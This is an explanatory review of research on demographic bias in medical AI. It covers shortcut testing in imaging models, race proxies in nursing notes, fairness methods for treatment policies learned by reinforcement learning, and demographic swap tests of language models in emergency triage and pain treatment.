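Shortcut testing varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute during training and measures whether the model's fairness changes as a result. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Under this definition, using an attribute like age is not necessarily a shortcut, because age can be a legitimate guide to disease.

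They gave an X-ray model two heads on one encoder, one for disease and one for age. Training the encoder then minimises, in effect,

disease error + λ × age error.

A positive λ pushes the encoder to represent age more strongly, while a negative λ makes age harder to predict. The study trained 125 models, using 25 values of λ with five random starts each, then froze every encoder and measured how well a linear model could predict age from its representations.

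To measure unfairness, the study estimated how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age, separately for patients with and without the disease, and averaged the sizes of the two slopes. A value of 0 means no steady trend with age. A value of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of age (e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105).

For fluid around the lungs, the researchers ran the test on the original NIH data and on two altered versions. In the biased version, they dropped many older patients without the condition and many younger patients with it. In the balanced version, they matched the ages of patients with and without the condition.

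| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer, which indicates a shortcut. The shortcut was weak in the original data and strong in the biased data.

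Among models that predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average unfairness was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384, 24 times as high, for those trained on biased data. These models encoded similar amounts of information about age, so measuring encoding alone would not have revealed the difference.

Brown and colleagues also found that models that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays used race as a shortcut. Models that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original.

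The result was different for a skin-disease model that encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was −0.18 and not significant. The difference between age groups may have another cause, such as acne looking different in older patients. The correlation is only weak evidence against a shortcut, however, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that was treated as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

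The test shows whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does. It needs a wide range of encoding strengths and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. Changing λ requires retraining the whole encoder, so other encoded features may change along with the encoding of age. In the original data, for example, models that encoded less information about age were also somewhat less accurate.

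### Correlations across models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a stronger link between encoding and unfairness. They trained many models on MIMIC-CXR with different settings, then measured how well each model encoded an attribute and how much its rate of missed disease differed between demographic groups. The correlation between the two was 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and air trapped around the lung. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but acknowledge that encoding an attribute doesn't by itself imply using it. Some training settings might increase both encoding and the gap without one causing the other.

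A model that encodes less demographic information doesn't always have a smaller performance gap between groups. Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce racial information in X-rays by cropping them to the area around the lungs or by masking everything outside the lungs. On CheXpert, cropping lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59, and the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. Masking lowered the AUROC for predicting race more, to 0.57, but the difference between groups was 0.079.

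### Changing the patient's sex or age in the image

A more direct test would compare a model's predictions for the same patient with only one attribute changed. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) calls a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction would stay the same. No one can observe the same patient with a different sex or race, so researchers have to generate the image with the changed attribute. The closest equivalent for a language model is to alter the demographic signal inside the model and check whether its recommendation changes.

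In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generated 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and counted how often a model changed its decision about fluid around the lungs. For an ordinary model trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, 14.3% of decisions changed. The figure rose to 15.8% for a model trained on data with a strong artificial link between sex and disease, and to 17.4% when the link was between age and disease.

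They also built biased models by adding a fixed amount to every woman's score. This leaves the AUROC within each sex unchanged, but their measure of how much predictions vary across the generated images rose from 0.020 to 0.050 at the largest bias. The method can therefore detect shifts that do not appear in AUROC gaps.

The 14.3% is hard to interpret because it combines changes of sex with changes of age, including very large changes of age. The generator may also alter signs of disease when it changes a patient's apparent age, in which case the model would be right to change its decision.

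### Where the tests agree and conflict

All these studies agree that finding demographic information in a model's representations doesn't prove that the model uses it, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. The studies reach different conclusions about whether X-ray models use race.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result for race |
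|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The finished embedding | AUROC | Almost no dependence |
| Glocker and colleagues | The prediction tasks and the mix of test patients | Overlap between race and disease signals | No strong evidence of use |
| Brown and colleagues | Encoding during training | Differences in error rates | A shortcut for enlarged hearts |
| Yang and colleagues | Training settings | Differences in missed disease | Larger gaps with stronger encoding |

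The choice of measure probably explains part of the conflict. The two studies that found a link measured error rates at a threshold, while Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, which is less sensitive to shifts in a group's scores. Race could therefore add almost nothing to a model's accuracy but still affect which patients it flags.

Differences in training may contribute to the disagreement but are unlikely to explain it alone. Brown and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their encoders to detect disease, so the encoders could learn any link between race and disease in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained only the heads on the hospital's labels, and most of the encoders they used had not been trained to detect disease. But the one encoder that had been trained on disease labels, from the NIH data, depended on race the least of the six. Glocker and colleagues also trained their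 encoders to detect disease and found no strong evidence that the encoders used race.

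## How does bias in past care reach treatment recommendations?

A model can repeat unequal care from the past without receiving the patient's race or sex. If clinicians treated one group less often than another group with the same needs, a model trained on their decisions can learn to recommend less treatment for patients who resemble the undertreated group.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital saw two groups of 1,000 patients, all of whom needed the same treatment. Clinicians treated 80% of group A and 56% of group B. The records don't state the group, but they contain a proxy, such as the wording of the notes, that indicates the correct group for 80% of the patients in each.

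| Proxy points to | Patients from A | Patients from B | Treated | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 752 | 75.2% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 608 | 60.8% |

If the records contain nothing else of use, the best model gives a score of 0.752 to patients in the first row and 0.608 to those in the second. The average score is 0.72 in group A (0.8 × 0.752 + 0.2 × 0.608) and 0.64 in group B. That gap of about 0.09 is much smaller than the gap of 0.24 in the clinicians' decisions. For two equally large groups and a proxy that is right for a share q of each,

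gap in average scores = (2q − 1)² × gap in past treatment.

The multiplier here is 0.36, so the proxy reproduces 36% of the gap. The multiplier would be 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that is right half the time.

The gap changes again when the hospital turns scores into recommendations. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model recommends treatment for everyone in the first row and nobody in the second, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This gap of 60 percentage points is two and a half times the gap in past care. With a cut-off of 0.6, the model recommends treatment for everyone and the gap disappears.

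Every patient needed treatment, so the model should have given them all the same score. Equal scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting who was treated, and using the proxy raises it to 0.58. Testing the model against past decisions would therefore make the proxy look like an improvement instead of revealing the problem.

### Race in redacted nursing notes

Ordinary nursing notes contain a proxy of this kind for race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center. All the patients had reported their race as Black or White.

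The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race from single words, then read through the words it relied on most to find explicit mentions of race. They deleted words that name a race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". At Columbia they also deleted area codes and the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could stand in for race.

They then trained new models on the remaining words. The best one combined logistic regression with decision trees and used all of a patient's notes together. Its AUROC for predicting race was 0.83 in MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia, and stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup they checked, including patients with diabetes and newborns in intensive care.

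Some of the signal comes from illnesses that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. But the words "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing skin damage on darker skin, but the notes alone can't prove it. If that is happening, a model that uses the notes to find patients with skin damage will miss the same people.

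Descriptions of patients and their families also differed by race. Among married women in MIMIC-III, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. At Columbia, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. One language model changed its prediction of a patient's race from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence describing the patient's family as loving and caring. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUROC for predicting race in MIMIC-III only from 0.83 to 0.73, so deleting a longer list of words would not stop models from inferring race.

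The researchers also showed each of 42 physicians ten redacted notes and asked whether each patient was Black or White. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. When they said they had some idea of the patient's race, they were right 40% of the time.

This doesn't show that the models would have outperformed the physicians on the same notes. Of the ten notes, a model had classified four correctly and four wrongly and was unsure about two, so it would also have scored about 50% on them. The best models also had all of a patient's notes, while the physicians had one. The survey does suggest that a physician who checks a recommendation against a note would struggle to tell whether the model had inferred race. It doesn't show whether physicians would follow a biased recommendation.

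### A simulation with biased decisions

Adam and colleagues then tested whether this signal could lead a model to recommend treatment unequally. They took the real, redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and simulated which patients needed treatment and which received it. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain, so need was equal in the two groups, but they assigned treatment to Black patients less often. With a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received treatment. The design imitates real disparities, such as the finding in earlier research that Black patients with acute pain were about 30% less likely than White patients to get pain relief in emergency care.

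The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the condition and the words in the notes. They varied the bias in the training data from 10 to 50 points and ran 100 simulations. A 10-point bias produced a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point bias produced one of nearly 10 points.

The model passed on about a third of the bias, close to the 0.36 in the worked example. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model couldn't predict race perfectly. But a different cut-off can make the gap larger than the original bias, as in the worked example.

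The experiment shows that redacting race doesn't stop biased decisions from affecting a model, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital. The researchers assigned the condition at random, so the notes held no information about who needed treatment, and race was the only systematic signal the model could learn from them. Real notes also describe symptoms, which could reduce the model's reliance on race or, if nurses record them unequally, add to the bias.

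### State, actions and reward

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. A treatment policy learned from past care depends on the patient's state, the actions clinicians took and the reward that defines a good outcome, and bias can enter through any of these.

**State.** If the recorded state understates a group's illness, the policy will underestimate that group's need. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Hispanic Americans reported fewer pain conditions than other groups despite being more sensitive to pain. A policy that sends counsellors to the patients who report the most pain would then send too few to Hispanic patients. Pulse oximeters can cause a similar error when they overstate oxygen levels in Black patients. Earlier decisions also affect later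 states, so a patient who received too little care last week may be sicker this week.

A policy trained to imitate clinicians copies their treatment habits. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses clinicians gave to sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. The network reached an AUROC of 0.83. In their plots, women tended to receive less vasopressor than men. The plots don't account for how ill the patients were, so they don't establish that the difference was unfair. But a policy that closely imitated these clinicians would reproduce the difference whether or not it was fair.

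Q-learning estimates the outcome of each treatment, so it doesn't have to copy clinicians. If the few patients in a group who received a treatment did well, the policy can recommend it to more of that group. But it needs enough examples, and the sepsis experiment with demographic inputs excluded treatments given less than 30% as often as the most common one. Suppose clinicians gave the most common treatment to half of the patients in each racial group, and gave a better one to 20% of White patients but only 10% of Black patients. The cutoff is 30% of one half, or 15%, so if the representation encodes race, the policy can recommend the better treatment to White patients but not to Black patients.

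A treatment policy maximises a reward based on recorded outcomes, which may differ from the patient's health. When the reward comes from patients' own reports, a group that reports fewer problems will appear to be doing well without extra help. When it comes from emergency visits, a group with poor access to hospitals may appear healthier than it is. Even when the reward measures the right outcome, the policy can treat groups unequally if treating one group improves the overall total more than treating another.

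### Counselling for opioid users

Wang and colleagues studied these problems with data from PowerED, a randomised trial for people at risk of opioid-related harms such as overdose or addiction. In one arm of the trial, a reinforcement learning system chose one of three types of contact for each patient every week for 12 weeks: an automated call of less than five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The system was meant to reduce opioid misuse while saving the counsellors' time.

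The reanalysis covers 207 patients from that arm. The state consisted of two weekly scores, one for pain and one for how much the pain interfered with the patient's life. The reward was 7 minus a self-reported score for risky opioid use. Wang and colleagues learned new policies from these records and compared how they would treat patients who differed in education, age, sex or ethnicity.

### Counterfactual fairness

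They judged the policies by counterfactual fairness, which requires that a patient would have had the same chance of each treatment if the patient had belonged to a different group. The definition depends on a causal model that splits each observation into the effect of the group and everything else about the patient. Write z for the patient's actual group, z′ for another group, and U for everything else. A policy is counterfactually fair if

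P(action a | group set to z′, U) = P(action a | group set to z, U)

for every action, every group and every point in time. The comparison changes the group and all its modelled effects on the patient's state, but keeps past treatments as they were.

This requirement is stricter than withholding the patient's group from the policy. In the pain example, a policy that never receives ethnicity still fails, because changing a patient's ethnicity would change the reported pain score and possibly the treatment. The requirement also differs from demographic parity, which doesn't depend on what would have happened to an individual had their group been different.

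### How the preprocessing works

Wang and colleagues estimate the state that each patient would have had in every group, then train the policy on the full set of estimates. For the first week, the estimate is

ŝ(z′) = s − average state in group z + average state in group z′.

Suppose reported pain averages 5 for Hispanic patients and 6 for other patients. A Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 gets the pair (5.5, 6.5), which lists the patient's score as a Hispanic patient and then as a non-Hispanic patient. A non-Hispanic patient who reports 6.5 gets the same pair, so any policy that uses only the pair must treat the two patients alike. The method subtracts the patient's own group average, as residualization does, but then adds each group's average back to produce the two scores.

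Later weeks are harder because last week's state affects this week's. For these the method uses

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′),

where μ is a model that predicts the next state from the previous state, the treatment and the group. Suppose that, after a live call, μ predicts 0.8 times last week's pain plus 1 for Hispanic patients, and 0.8 times last week's pain plus 1.2 for others. The Hispanic patient above has a predicted score of 5.4. If the patient reports 5.0, that is 0.4 below the prediction. As a non-Hispanic patient, the same person would have started at 6.5 and had a predicted score of 6.4. Subtracting the same 0.4 gives 6.0, so the second pair is (5.0, 6.0).

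The method estimates rewards in the same way, then averages them across groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn from the processed records. Wang and colleagues prove that if the way patients respond doesn't change over time, the best counterfactually fair policy needs only the current estimated states, not the whole history.

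The method requires a record of each patient's group, both during training and in use, because the group determines which average to subtract. A hospital that stopped recording ethnicity could not apply it.

### Results for the opioid policies

The table compares four policies. The full policy receives the sensitive attribute, the unaware policy only omits it, the fair policy uses the preprocessing, and the random policy ignores the patient's state. Unfairness is the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed. Value is the estimated total reward, with later rewards discounted.

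| Attribute | Unfairness: full | Unfairness: unaware | Unfairness: fair | Value: full | Value: unaware | Value: fair | Value: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 57.09 | 57.01 | 57.05 | 56.61 |
| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 57.29 | 57.21 | 57.11 | 56.66 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 57.20 | 56.96 | 56.95 | 56.53 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 56.87 | 57.00 | 56.93 | 56.54 |

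The full policy had the highest value for education, age and sex, but was by far the least fair for all four attributes. It tended to give more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. The random policy has an unfairness of zero by definition, because it treats everyone without regard to their condition.

Most of the improvement in fairness came from omitting the attribute. For sex, omitting it reduced unfairness from 0.61 to 0.08, and the preprocessing reduced it to 0.07. The preprocessing helped more with ethnicity, for which the policy that omitted it still had an unfairness of 0.21.

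Omitting the attribute may have worked well because the state contained only two pain scores, which probably revealed little about the patient's group. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulations modelled on the trial, with 1,000 patients each. They added a constant to one group's pain scores, and the unaware policy became less fair as the constant grew. The preprocessed policy was fairer than both the full and the unaware policies. A learned representation of a hospital record usually reveals far more about age, sex and race than two pain scores do, so omitting those attributes would probably work less well.

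The differences in value are too small to show how much value is lost by making the policy fair. The fair policy was at most 0.25 below the full policy, and the reported uncertainty in each value was about 0.2 to 0.5. Even the random policy was only 0.3 to 0.7 below the full policy. In fully artificial data, however, where the researchers knew how patients would respond, the full policy earned the most reward and the fair policy earned somewhat less.

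The unfairness figures are also estimates, because Wang and colleagues used a generative model to produce the data each patient would have had as a member of the other groups. They tested the policies on a fifth of the data, or about 41 patients, and repeated the analysis with ten random seeds.

### Limits of counterfactual fairness

The correction is the same whether a group underreports its pain or has less pain. If Hispanic patients in the example underreport their pain by one point, the adjusted scores reflect their need more accurately. If they really have one point less pain, the method treats a patient with less need like one with more. Deciding whether to correct a difference therefore requires evidence from outside the data. This matters particularly for age, which can change both the risk of a disease and the benefit of treating it.

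Counterfactual fairness also requires fair decisions only from now on, so it doesn't compensate a patient who received too few counselling calls in earlier weeks. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version that would, and they expect it to lower the policy's value.

Another assumption is that the patient-specific part of the state adds to the part that the group explains. This fails if scores are more spread out in one group than in another. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches patients by their rank within each group instead. Suppose pain scores average 5 in one group and 6 in another, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and the same bell-shaped distribution. A patient in the first group with a score of 6 is one standard deviation above average. The additive method gives this patient a score of 7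 in the second group, while matching by rank gives 8. Matching by rank still assumes that a patient's rank would stay the same in the other group, which no data can confirm.

*PyCFRL* (2025) provides software for the additive method. It requires every patient's record to have the same number of time steps. This suits a 12-week programme but not intensive care, where patients leave or die at different times.

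### Equal treatment and equal benefit

Giving groups the same treatment can produce very different benefits. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, separate fairness in actions from fairness in outcomes. Their method, FairPol, handles a single yes-or-no decision, not a series of them. It offers these constraints:

- Action fairness requires recommendations to be independent of the sensitive attribute. This is demographic parity applied to treatment.
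- Envy-free fairness limits the difference in average benefit between groups to a chosen amount, α.
- Max-min fairness makes the average benefit of the worst-off group as large as possible.

The last two are forms of value fairness, where a policy's value is the average outcome if everyone follows its recommendations.

An invented example shows how they conflict. Suppose a treatment adds two healthy years for each patient in a group that makes up 70% of the population, and takes one year from everyone else. An unrestricted policy treats only the first group, for an average gain of 1.4 years. Action fairness requires the policy to treat both groups at the same rate. Treating everyone then gives the highest average gain, 1.1 years, but harms the second group. If the policy must also satisfy max-min fairness, it treats nobody and the average gain is zero.

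FairPol enforces action fairness by training an encoder to produce a representation that predicts the outcome but not the sensitive attribute. One network tries to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that network's guesses uninformative. A policy then learns from the representation. For envy-free fairness, it maximises

average value − λ × largest difference in value between groups,

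where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. For max-min fairness, it maximises the value of the group with the lowest value.

Frauen and colleagues first tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated loan applicants. The table gives the estimated values for one version of the method. Both value-fair policies also had to satisfy action fairness.

| Policy | Everyone | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
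| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Action and envy-free fairness | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Action and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness removed nearly all the benefit to the smaller group and barely affected the larger one. Adding max-min fairness restored the smaller group's benefit but halved the larger group's. The paper describes the max-min policy as better for the worst-off group than the unrestricted policy, but that group's figure is 0.73 under the max-min policy and 0.74 under the unrestricted one. The paper's own proof shows that no improvement was possible, because a policy that can use the sensitive attribute can already do its best for each group separately. Max-min fairness therefore makes a difference only when action fairness rules this out.

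The losses in value were much smaller in real data from the 2008 Oregon health insurance experiment, which offered around 30,000 uninsured adults free insurance through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Frauen and colleagues learned policies that assign insurance to reduce medical costs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Action fairness lowered the estimated value from 0.137 to 0.130, with declines for both men and women. The gap between them hardly changed (0.064 before and 0.067 after). Adding the envy-free constraint left the gap at 0.067, while max-min fairness narrowed it to 0.057. Most of these differences are close to the reported uncertainty. The policies also assign insurance, not treatment, so the results provide only indirect evidence about medical treatment.

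### Rationing ventilators

Unequal recommendations can arise even when the records contain no rationing decisions to copy. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) simulated a ventilator shortage in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, using the records of 11,773 intensive-care admissions in which the patient had received a ventilator. They assumed the real hospitals had enough ventilators. Each day in the simulation, a policy chose which new patients would get a ventilator, and those who did not get one died.

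The basic reward adds one point for each survivor and subtracts one for each death and a small amount for each ventilator in use. With about half of the ventilators unavailable, the policy trained on this reward gave ventilators to 84% of White patients who needed one and 72% of Black patients who did. The gap was smaller under an existing protocol based on the SOFA severity score, which gave ventilators to 79% of White patients and 74% of Black patients.

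Black patients in the records needed ventilators for an average of 5.9 days, compared with 4.3 for White patients. A policy meant to save as many lives as possible with few ventilators may give priority to patients who will need them briefly. But length of use can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients needed ventilators for an average of 6.5 days and the policy gave one to 82% of them.

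Li and colleagues then added a penalty that grows as the racial makeup of patients on ventilators departs from that of all patients who need one. The share of Black patients who received a ventilator rose to 80%, and the share of White patients fell to 83%. Survival was 84.8% of what it would have been without a shortage before the penalty and 85.4% after, so fairness had no visible downside here, unlike in the loan simulation. The result depends on the simulated shortage, although they report similar improvements when patients without a ventilator didn't die immediately.

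### Care programmes and deployed systems

A fairness constraint can also determine which records a policy learns from. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used past records from a programme that contacts Medicaid patients with complex needs by phone, text message or home visit. They predicted each patient's risk of an adverse event and trained the policy only on low-risk situations. In one version, they set a separate risk limit for each group so that the same share of records, about 88%, counted as safe in every group.

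This equalises the training data but not the number of people in each group who get a visit. The estimated value was almost identical for the fair policy, a policy that copied past staff decisions and a policy with one risk limit for everyone (all about −0.166). Basu and colleagues attribute this to rare adverse events and to an evaluation model with few inputs. The results therefore can't show whether one policy would help patients more than the others. Basu and colleagues also warn that the method cannot repair bias in the underlying data, such as unrecorded adverse events.

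None of these fairness methods was used to choose care for real patients. The ventilator policies ran in a simulation built from hospital records, and the opioid, insurance and Medicaid analyses used existing records. The original PowERED system assigned calls to real patients without a fairness constraint. But the unfairness figures are for policies that Wang and colleagues learned afterwards, so they don't show that the trial itself favoured any group.

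The stronger evidence from practice concerns a simpler kind of model. Adam and colleagues cite research on algorithms that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithms predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for health. Although they did not use race as an input, the health systems referred far fewer Black patients than similar White patients. If a health system spends less on one group than on equally ill patients in another, a model can predict costs accurately and still underestimate that group's need for care.

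## Do language models' recommendations change with the patient's demographics?

Language models can change a medical recommendation when only the patient's stated demographics change. How often this happens depends on the model, the task and the attribute. In tests from 2026, some models rated women in the emergency department as less urgent than otherwise identical men, but race and sex made no consistent difference to the pain treatment models recommended.

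### How a swap test works

In a swap test, researchers give a model the same clinical case twice, with one demographic attribute changed, and compare the answers. This is easier with text than with X-rays because they only need to replace a few words. If the answers differ by more than chance, the new wording caused the difference. The test can't show why the model responded to the new wording, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out.

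Researchers can state a demographic attribute directly ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), imply it with a name, or add a line about the patient's circumstances. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added one phrase at a time, such as a note that the patient needed an interpreter, without changing the symptoms, vital signs or examination findings.

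Some differences in a model's recommendations are medically justified. Abdominal pain in a young woman could be a complication of pregnancy, so a model should suggest a pregnancy test for her but not for a man. To separate justified differences from bias, researchers exclude conditions that affect only one sex, ask doctors to choose cases in which the patient's demographics are irrelevant, or compare the model's answers with clinical guidelines. Some cases remain hard to judge. Heart attacks are more common in middle-aged men than in women of the same age, so if a model rates a man's chest pain as more urgent, the difference could reflect a real difference in risk or doctors' tendency to undertreat women.

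Language models also change some of their answers when they receive the same prompt again. Researchers call the share of answers that change on a repeat the noise floor. If 12% of answers change after a demographic swap and 11% change on a repeat, the swap explains little of the change.

*Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam whose answers, according to two medical experts, didn't depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Adding these details changed up to 15% of one model's answers and up to 23% of another's, while replacing "patient" with "person" changed only 2%. Both models are now obsolete. They answered only about 40% of the four-option questions correctly, so many of their answers were probably close to guesses.

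### The 2025 study of emergency cases

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger swap test in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models' triage priority, testing, treatment and mental health assessment changed with the patient's background even though the clinical details were identical.

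*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that language models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when cases were labelled as Black or homeless. They recommended advanced imaging, such as CT scans, more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for patients with low incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple comparisons.

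The models recommended more care for several of these groups, but more care isn't necessarily better. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral can distract from a physical cause. Some differences could be reasonable, since a homeless patient may need different follow-up, but Omar and colleagues found no support for them in clinical reasoning or guidelines. The sixfold ratio also doesn't show how many patients the difference would affect, because rises from 1% to 6% and from 10% to 60% are both sixfold.

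UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models.

### Women and men in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five newer models on 9,346 pairs of cases built from emergency records in the MIMIC collection. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models rated urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers left out obstetric cases and didn't swap the gender in 22 other sex-linked cases, such as prostate complaints.

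They also ran each pair with the name, age and gender removed. The two versions should then be identical, so any differences show roughly how noisy the model is. The last column of the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did.

| Model | Ratings that differed after the swap | Ratings that differed with demographics removed | Women rated less urgent ÷ men rated less urgent |
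|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Of the five models, only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly changed more ratings when the gender was swapped than when the two versions were identical. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, ratings differed about as often or more often between identical versions. All five models still exceed the 5% rate of changed ratings that Young and Matthews count as evidence that a model responds to gender.

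The direction of the changes is more informative for DeepSeek. Noise should affect women and men equally, but with demographics included, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. With demographics removed, the ratio of these two rates was 1.00. Comparing group averages would have missed this difference. The share of patients DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent categories differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men, within the 5 points Young and Matthews had set as acceptable.

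The cause differed between models. When the researchers changed the gender but kept the name, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, while Gemini's fell to 1.00. Gemini therefore favoured men only when the name changed too.

Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. It barely changed DeepSeek's ratio (2.12), and it increased GPT-4.1-Nano's share of differing ratings from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models agree less with the nurses' original ratings. Removing the name, age and gender worked well for Gemini, whose agreement with the nurses fell only from 0.598 to 0.584, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek's agreement fell further, from 0.535 to 0.446, perhaps because age matters in triage.

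When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They attribute the remaining imbalance to age, but both versions of a case give the same age. Leftover gendered words or differences between runs seem more likely explanations.

Even when the patient's demographics were not swapped, the models matched the nurses' exact rating in only 35% to 44% of cases. The written cases also leave out things a nurse would notice, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

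### Race and sex in pain treatment

Doctors treat pain differently depending on the patient's race and sex, so a model that learned from medical text might repeat those differences. Young and Matthews tested this in November 2026 with 17 models, some in several configurations (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026). They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a collection written by a clinician. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others implied them with a name.

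In an early trial, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, the four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so those answers could not reveal bias. The researchers replaced the ratings in their own cases with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

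The evidence on opioids is less precise. The Q-Pain results can't rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in every model. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the cases may have been too clear-cut to reveal much difference between demographic groups.

The choice of names can also mislead researchers. Gemma 3, one of the smaller models, rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, whose average rating was 7.67, while every other name averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the model would have seemed biased against White men.

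The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

### Do the effects persist in newer models?

Tests on other tasks give mixed results:

- **Exam questions.** In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers in 5,400 comparisons. OpenBioLLM changed more than 80% of its answers with one of the descriptions, while MedGemma was the most stable.
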